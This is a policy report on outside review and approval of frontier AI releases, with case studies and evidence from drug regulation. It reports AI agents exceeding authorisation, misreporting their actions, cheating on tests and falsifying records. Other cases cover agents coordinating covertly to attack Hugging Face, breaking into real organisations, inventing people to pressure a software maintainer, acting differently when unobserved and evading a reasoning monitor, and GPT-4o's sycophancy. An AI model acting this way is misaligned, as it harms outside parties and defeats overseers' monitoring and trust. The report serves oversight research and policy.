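OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. On 28 September it said it had shelved the plan after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI found more of this deceptive behaviour in Astra than in the previous model.

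Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the new model's persistence and its safety. The model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often when a task became difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that the model would do unsafe or unauthorised things to finish a job. An evaluator who measured only completed tasks could have counted the persistence as an improvement.

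No public evidence suggests that outside reviewers had any part in the decision. Both press accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report, attribute the decision to internal testing and mention no outside reviewer of GPT-6.1. UK AISI found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. That finding concerns similar behaviour in a different model, and nothing published connects it to the decision on GPT-6.1. An outside assessor might still have tested GPT-6.1 confidentially, under the contract terms described earlier.

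The case shows that a developer can hold back an important product even when nobody can force it to. But OpenAI made the decision under unusual scrutiny. Days earlier it had disclosed that a different model had escaped its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, and it had paused much of its work on its most powerful models. Its behaviour that week is weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny and with a rival about to launch.

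Outsiders also cannot check the standard OpenAI applied. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts give no score or limit. If OpenAI releases a revised version, readers will not know whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard, unless it publishes the results for both versions.

### The voluntary system in the United States

Under its 2024 and 2026 agreements with the five developers, CAISI can give comments and test results but cannot veto a release. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an order that changed the government's terminology.

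On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that he had revoked President Biden's AI order 17 months earlier. That order had required some developers to report their safety tests to the government but, like the new one, did not make them wait for permission to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026).

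The White House finished the testing framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers hacking ability. Even a perfect result would therefore leave biological misuse and deception untested. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a tester who started at once would have just enough time for the 20 business days the EU Code recommends, with none left for repairs.

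The government does not appear to have published the framework. It was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI did submit GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite their September agreement, which followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

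The public can therefore conclude very little from this review, because a model that passed, one that failed and one that never took part would all look the same from outside. Officials have a good reason to keep the details of attacks secret. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that this doesn't justify hiding the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model, and publishing those would do little to help an attacker.

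Developers must also consider the government's other powers. Earlier in 2026, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Homeland Security News Wire described the measure as export controls. So a US agency without a veto may test a model while another part of the government restricts who can have it. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review may reasonably wonder how officials would respond if it refused.

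### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers:

- controls that monitor models in training and use, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models out of systems they should not enter
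- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The Accord is voluntary and says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". None of the four layers requires a developer to wait for the auditor before release. The summary also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, so the result could be a substantial AAL-2 audit or a short review of documents.

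According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with the administration on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day. Some companies may therefore hire an auditor a month before they have settled the standards it will check. During that month, the auditor can usefully comment on the draft standards, but a company should not describe those comments as a completed audit.

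CNA lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. It does not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

Some states are making outside checks compulsory. Illinois has a law that requires safety audits starting in 2028, and in October California passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors. A legal requirement ensures that an audit takes place, but it gives the auditor the power to approve or refuse a release only if the law also makes the release depend on the audit's findings. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

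The administration's AI task force also took a firmer line on 9 October, when it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The guidance that ExecutiveGov described, which covers incidents during training and evaluation, makes notifying the government voluntary. Until the task force names a legal basis for the requirement, developers can't be sure what happens to a company that doesn't report an incident.

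### The US request to hold models back from UK AISI

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI, the UK government's reviewer, until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first and called this the policy for every new frontier model.

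Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It explained that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, which is consistent with the request but doesn't prove that the request was the reason. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee and added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

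The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since changed its mind, and that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute without displeasing the government. Reuters repeated the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but had received no response from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the only evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's account.

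UK AISI could lose access in this way because it had no legal right to it. A rule that the US tests first could do harm even without a ban. If the British team can start only after a 30-day American review, the developer must either postpone the launch or give the team only the days left before it. Readers of system cards from this period should not assume that a developer avoided UK AISI because it had something to hide.

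### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models but does not require approval before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes this risk for models that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

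Developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to writing a report before release that describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also commit to having qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

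Signatories must give the report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, by the time they put the model on the European market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Officials may therefore read the full report after the public has started using the model. For serious incidents, the Code's deadline for a first report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

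Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access that may include source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

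The AI Act differs from an approval system mainly in what happens when the authority does nothing. Under an approval system, the developer has to persuade the authority that the model meets the requirements, and the model stays unreleased until the authority approves it. Under the AI Act, the developer can release the model if officials are slow, and the Commission has to build a case for acting against it.

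Timing matters most when harm can't be reversed. The Commission can order a company to switch off a chatbot, but only a decision before release can prevent copies of an open model like gpt-oss from spreading.

Under the Act, the AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding measures. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. That would solve one weakness of the American and British arrangements, which are voluntary and let a company drop its promises.

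### The case for an approval power

People usually want an authority that can refuse a release because developers face commercial pressure. An approval rule would hold back every company it covered, so a developer could wait without losing customers to the others. Developers can't easily agree among themselves to wait because, as Crowell & Moring noted, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that developers coordinated to "pace" AI development.

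OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, which supports the voluntary system, but one case is weak evidence that every developer would do the same under any degree of pressure. Defenders of the voluntary system can also object that a single national authority would leave foreign competitors free to continue, which is a good argument for international coordination.

Supporters also argue that developers can ignore findings. An authority could have required Apollo's retest of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it. Critics reply that reviewers can be wrong, and Apollo itself later had doubts about its advice. Publication and powers like the Commission's may be enough for many disputes. They help less when a finding is serious, the developer keeps it confidential, and the harm would come soon after release.

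### The case against it

Opponents argue that the tests are too immature to justify approving or refusing a release. In Semafor, the journalist Reed compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. He saw little expectation that anyone could truly certify a model as safe. An authority that tried might block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

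A release decision could rest on whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, answered every serious finding, and let an outsider retest the fixes. An auditor at AAL-2 could confirm most of that without claiming that the model is safe. A developer could still follow every step and release a model with a danger that nobody knew how to test for. But a procedural check would catch skipped tests and missing retests, and it seems easier to justify today than a general verdict on safety.

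Approval would also take time, perhaps a lot if every small update needed a new decision. An authority could limit its reviews to large jumps in ability and work to a deadline. But if a release goes ahead automatically when time runs out, an understaffed authority approves models by default, and understaffing is likely because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

Approval could also falsely reassure users, who might stop looking for problems even if the authority had tested only for hacking or checked only paperwork. Voluntary testing poses the same danger when a company advertises that a government institute examined its model. Because the American framework is secret, such a claim is almost impossible to judge. An authority could reduce the danger by publishing its criteria and what it did not test, though many users would probably notice only the approval.

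The effect on candour is harder to address. OpenAI and Anthropic told government testers about known weaknesses in 2025, but a company would have reason to share less with a body that could use the same information to stop a launch. A legislature could require disclosure and punish concealment, but people can comply with such a law and still not volunteer a half-formed worry. It could also keep the advisers separate from the authority that decides, but it would then have to define when an adviser must report a dangerous finding to that authority, and engineers would become guarded about findings that might have to be reported.

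The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed suggests that voluntary dialogue does not guarantee candour either. Nobody has measured how much less developers would tell a reviewer who could block a release.

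## Problems that outside review missed or came too late to catch

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A power to refuse releases would not have stopped them, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. Other failures had different causes, and starting a dialogue earlier would help with only some of those failures.

| Why review did not prevent the failure | How an observer could recognise it | Case |
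|---|---|---|
| The harm came before review began | The harm predates any reviewer's access, or nobody had planned a review | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| The question was outside the reviewer's scope | The evidence sits in the test records, but nobody had the task of looking for it | An early Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 |
| The test did not resemble real use | The problem appears readily once someone builds a test that matches the situation | Claude Mythos 5 in a faulty hacking exercise |
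| The model behaved differently under test | Its behaviour changes when only the signs of testing or observation change | Claude Mythos 5 under questioning |
| The developer heard a warning and overruled it | Someone objected before the release decision | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| The review itself caused the harm | The damage traces back to a test | Tests at Irregular and UK AISI |

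One incident can have several of these causes, as the repeated appearance of Mythos 5 suggests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and ran the models without many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and some of them may have no solution.

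Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through outside testing, but testing one agent alone could hardly show what hundreds would do together.

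Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents were soon communicating again.

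Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

If an outsider had asked OpenAI in June which activities it monitored, they might have found a serious gap. OpenAI used automated monitors to check the models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its updated monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

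It is unclear whether an outsider would have achieved more than OpenAI's own staff, who saw the warning signs in May but did not get them to the right people. A reviewer would have needed access to training and internal testing, and someone with authority to stop the runs would have had to listen.

### Six days on site

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation, which took three visits totalling six days. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, of two days.

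At first the three investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, as well as over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

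The extra visits provided enough evidence to correct many press reports, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises. The agents could already produce those answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

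Other matters remained out of reach:

- The investigators could not run the main model again under changed conditions. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves.
- Their agreed period ended on 13 July and began on 26 June. It left out the agents' earlier communication during training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.
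- They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out that agents had altered other records.

AI agents did much of the investigators' analysis and produced over a thousand pages, with errors that the humans took some time to notice. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the investigators lacked good ways to understand many agents working together, as Mother Jones reported. The broad findings rest on many messages and transcripts, so they are probably more reliable than the exact counts or the account of any one agent's motives.

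OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had contained over 100. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from cases they marked in the text. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced their drafting. They stood by their conclusions, but a mild tone in such a report is not evidence that the incident was minor.

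### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, the outside security firm. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

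In the runs that did the most damage, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported. The companies blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular said that no model had escaped a secure environment and that no problems remained open.

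Irregular had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which is easy to confuse with these incidents. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warned against treating the incidents and the attack as the failure of a single evaluator. At Irregular, nobody had checked a connection that was supposed to be closed, and a checklist could have caught that it was open. OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were in place, so OpenAI needed stronger isolation and someone watching the runs.

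A third kind of problem arose when UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. In July 2026, it ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the maintainer, who still refused the code. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

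Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about 21%. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions formed one connected effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some prompts also misled agents into thinking the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

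The institute's test put outsiders at risk, but it revealed behaviour that Anthropic had not predicted from its own pre-release checks. A better-contained test might have revealed the same behaviour without involving real people.

Better dialogue would probably have helped most with the tests at Irregular. Before the first run, Anthropic and Irregular needed to agree on whether the machines were online, and then check. Talking about the model months earlier would not have helped if nobody raised that question. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and said it had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. Its report does not show whether talking with the developers would have changed the choice.

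### New rules for hacking tests

Anthropic stopped its outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models while it tightened the rules. By 31 August it had resumed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

- Keep the test environment offline by default and verify this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, agree with Anthropic on how to detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.
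- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction that remains valid if someone configures the environment wrongly, while "you do not have internet access" may simply become false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

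UK AISI is introducing similar monitoring and finer controls on internet access, and its staff must now justify using that access. It is also adding checks that exercises can be solved. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

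These rules make tests safer, but they can also hide the behaviour that caused the incidents. If every exercise has a solution and every prompt sets clear limits, reviewers will not learn what a model does when an exercise is broken or its limits are vague. Reviewers therefore need a separate test of those cases, in an environment that only imitates the internet. Anthropic has added such a test to its pre-release checks.

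### Evidence that nobody was looking for

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test that Irregular built. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, apparently without knowing about the incident.

The evidence had existed since January, but the exercise was meant to measure whether the model could retrieve a hidden piece of information, not whether it stayed within bounds while doing so. Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A reviewer could have reported the score correctly and still missed the break-in.

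The test took place before release, so starting earlier would not have solved this. Anthropic and Irregular could have asked a broader question and assigned someone to read the transcripts, much as METR did when it checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results for cheating.

Outside review did help bring the incident to light. In August, while collecting material for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The agreement for METR's investigation runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. METR's November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted.

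### Why test results predict real use poorly

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. After the incidents it built one, with an AI system simulating the outside world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

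An outsider could have proposed such a test before release, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that anyone did. Such a test is also much easier to design after an incident has shown what to include. The percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the AI system running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in practice.

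OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. Running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Tests of the public product may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves in the company's research systems.

In September 2026, evaluators described this to NPR as a general weakness of their field. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results revealed much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, said researchers had not worked out how to test even the simplest systems well. Each step from a model to a complete product, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

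But they did not dismiss the results entirely. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluations were still among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models cheat to complete the task at hand rather than to serve a long-term goal. A reviewer can make a result more useful by asking where else the developer runs the model. CAISI later found flaws in the released ChatGPT Agent, which is a reason to also ask what the developer will add before launch.

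### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make even a realistic test misleading, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement quoted by NPR that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when they think nobody is watching.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the model can recognise some of the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw appears in 10% of the situations that a model treats as real. If the model treats 50 tests as real, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is about 0.5%. If it recognises 40 of them as tests and behaves well in those, only ten can reveal the flaw, and the chance of missing it rises to about 35%. In both cases, a reviewer whose tests miss the flaw sees the same 50 clean results.

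Mythos 5's results showed that awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. In 76% of its harmful runs in Anthropic's imitation exercise, its written reasoning described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

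The models were right that the exercise was a simulation, so their behaviour there may overstate the danger in real settings. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification for attacking real systems during the July incident. Anthropic replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain what it did.

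Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the harm. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is direct evidence that the prospect of being observed changed its answers, although they were inconsistent across attempts.

Such reasoning can mislead monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. Reviewers who can read a model's reasoning should therefore also review its actions without it.

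In its first account of the July incidents, Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model, an internal research version, stopped once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually continued the attack, which shows how easily a single run can mislead. Anthropic also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models' behaviour.

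Testing an earlier checkpoint would not solve the problem if that version could also detect tests. Reviewers could instead examine records of ordinary internal use, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research and METR will have some evidence of this kind in their embedded assessments at OpenAI, but no published result yet shows how much difference it makes.

### The GPT-4o update

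On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, explains that the update had passed automated tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were OpenAI's own testers, not outside reviewers. The company's release process had no dedicated test for excessive agreement, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable results. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

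The new version's flattery partly accounted for its trial results. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training, and people often give good ratings to answers that please them. For the same reason, a trial that measured whether users liked the new version was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

Outside reviewers might have measured what made the testers uneasy, for example by checking how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan. Researchers had already studied excessive agreement in language models. But OpenAI's account does not mention any outside warning about this update, and the company could have overruled outsiders as it did the testers. The testers lacked a rule requiring OpenAI to investigate their concern before launch.

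OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the other results looked good. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a formal warning system also needs people who take its alerts seriously. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises that could teach a model to cheat, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use too long.

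## What early consultation has achieved for drugs, reactors and aircraft

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but no rule required the company to settle them before launch. Makers of drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft discuss their doubts with a regulator years before the product is ready, knowing the regulator will later decide whether they may sell or build it. Researchers have compared drug companies that followed early advice with those that did not, but the evidence used here for reactors and aircraft comes from individual cases.

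### How drug regulators give advice

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. Pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, are usually in phase 3. They are expensive and can take years, so a company wants to know beforehand whether the regulator will accept the trial design.

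The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, answers companies' questions through a service called scientific advice. A company describes its plans, asks specific questions and proposes its own answers. According to EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, a company may ask whether a trial will last long enough or whether it will compare the drug with the right alternative. The company may not ask whether finished results are good enough for approval, because EMA answers that only when it assesses the application. Jan Regnström (2017) explained in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* that the procedure takes at most 70 days.

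The advice does not legally bind EMA or the company, but a company that ignores it takes a risk, because the committee that adopts the advice also assesses the later application. Regnström, who worked in the agency's Scientific Advice Office, said the advice reflects the standards of evidence that the committee will apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies in six types of meeting, including one for unusual products that have not yet reached human trials and another for one or two narrow questions (FDA, 2026). The meeting at the end of phase 2 matters most here, because the company can still change its phase 3 trials. The company should send its plans at least a month ahead, and FDA records any agreement in the minutes.

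Under the federal regulation *§ 312.47 Meetings* (eCFR), FDA must presume that trials run according to that agreement are sufficient in objective and design, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The presumption does not cover the results, so a well-designed trial can still show that the drug doesn't work.

If a company disagrees with FDA's advice, it may go ahead with its own design. FDA Law Blog's *What's a Sponsor to Do?* (2021) points out that the company cannot challenge the advice through FDA's formal dispute procedure, because FDA regards advice as a recommendation, not a regulatory action. The company may then have to spend millions of dollars on phase 3 before it gets a decision it can appeal.

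### Receiving advice and following it

Regnström summarised an analysis of 188 European applications decided between 2004 and 2007. Of these, 59 had received advice on at least one of three features of the pivotal trials: the main outcome measured, the comparison treatment, and the statistical methods. The companies had followed the advice in 39 of those 59 cases.

Companies that received advice had almost the same odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of failure) as companies that received none, at 0.96 times as high. Compared with companies that received no advice, those that followed the advice they got had odds about 15 times as high, and those that did not follow it had odds about a sixth as high.

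These odds ratios make the difference in probability seem larger than it is. If companies without advice had a 70% chance of approval, odds 15 times as high would mean a chance of about 97% for companies with it. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 111, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, studied 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. Of the 143 applications with relevant advice, they could judge whether the company had followed it in 118. The table uses their counts, but the figures for applications without advice are calculated by subtraction.

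| Group | Applications | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant advice | 89 | 62 | 70% |
| Relevant advice received | 143 | 106 | 74% |
| Trial plan acceptable to the advisers, and advice followed | 38 | 32 | 84% |
| Plan not acceptable at first, but advice followed | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Plan not acceptable, and advice not followed | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The first two rows differ by only four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The last two differ by 45 points, although the advisers had objected to the original plan in both groups. Companies that changed a faulty plan did about as well as those whose plan had been acceptable from the start.

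One further company had an acceptable plan, changed the main outcome it would measure, and still won approval. Including that company, 13 of the 30 applications that did not follow the advice were approved, or 43%. Of the 88 that did follow it, either 74 or 75 were approved, because the charts in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* differ by one.

The study found hardly any benefit from seeking advice without following it. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, confused the two and reported the 41% as the approval rate for drugs whose makers had not sought advice. The rate for those drugs was about 70%. A reader of the magazine's report would wrongly conclude that seeking advice doubles the chance of approval.

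In the same study, companies followed advice more often when they received it before their pivotal trials (70 of 90, or 78%) than while the trials were under way (18 of 28, or 64%). A company that has already enrolled patients may find it too expensive to change the outcome it measures, even if it accepts the criticism. The second group is small, though, and companies that ask late may also be less well organised.

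### Why these results do not prove that advice works

In these studies, companies that followed advice won approval more often, but they chose whether to follow it, and those that did may have had more money, more experience or a better drug. In the 2004–2007 analysis, large companies followed advice 84% of the time and small ones 25%, and larger companies were also more likely to win approval. Following advice still predicted approval after adjusting for company size, so size alone does not explain the result. The analysis could not fully account for other differences, such as staff quality or how promising the drug was.

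EMA raised an average of 5.2 major objections to applications that followed the advice and 9.6 to those that did not. Hofer and colleagues judged compliance only on the design of clinical trials, yet the largest gap was in objections about manufacturing quality and pre-clinical work (1.6 against 4.3). Objections about clinical efficacy differed less (2.7 against 3.9). Advice on trial design is unlikely to improve manufacturing, so the companies that followed it were probably better prepared in general.

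Approval also took less time when companies had followed the advice (367 days compared with 428). Better preparation could account for some of that difference too.

Other differences between products can hide a benefit of early advice. Among the cancer drugs studied in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 78 applicants had sought EMA's advice and 18 had not. Most of the products without advice were not the first of their kind, so their makers could copy trial designs that regulators had already accepted. If companies mostly seek advice on harder products, similar approval rates with and without advice might mean that the advice helped those products do as well as the easier ones.

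These studies measured approval rather than safety, and the committee that gives the advice also judges the application. A company that runs the trial the committee asked for is more likely to satisfy it. The advice helps the company, and it should also benefit patients if the committee asks for good trials. But neither study counted how many patients were harmed after approval, so neither can show that early advice keeps dangerous products from reaching the public.

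### The American evidence

Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) examined 77 applications submitted to FDA between 2002 and 2004, 36 of which FDA had approved at the first review. FDA had commissioned the consulting firm to find out why it approved some drugs at the first review and others only after the applicant submitted more evidence.

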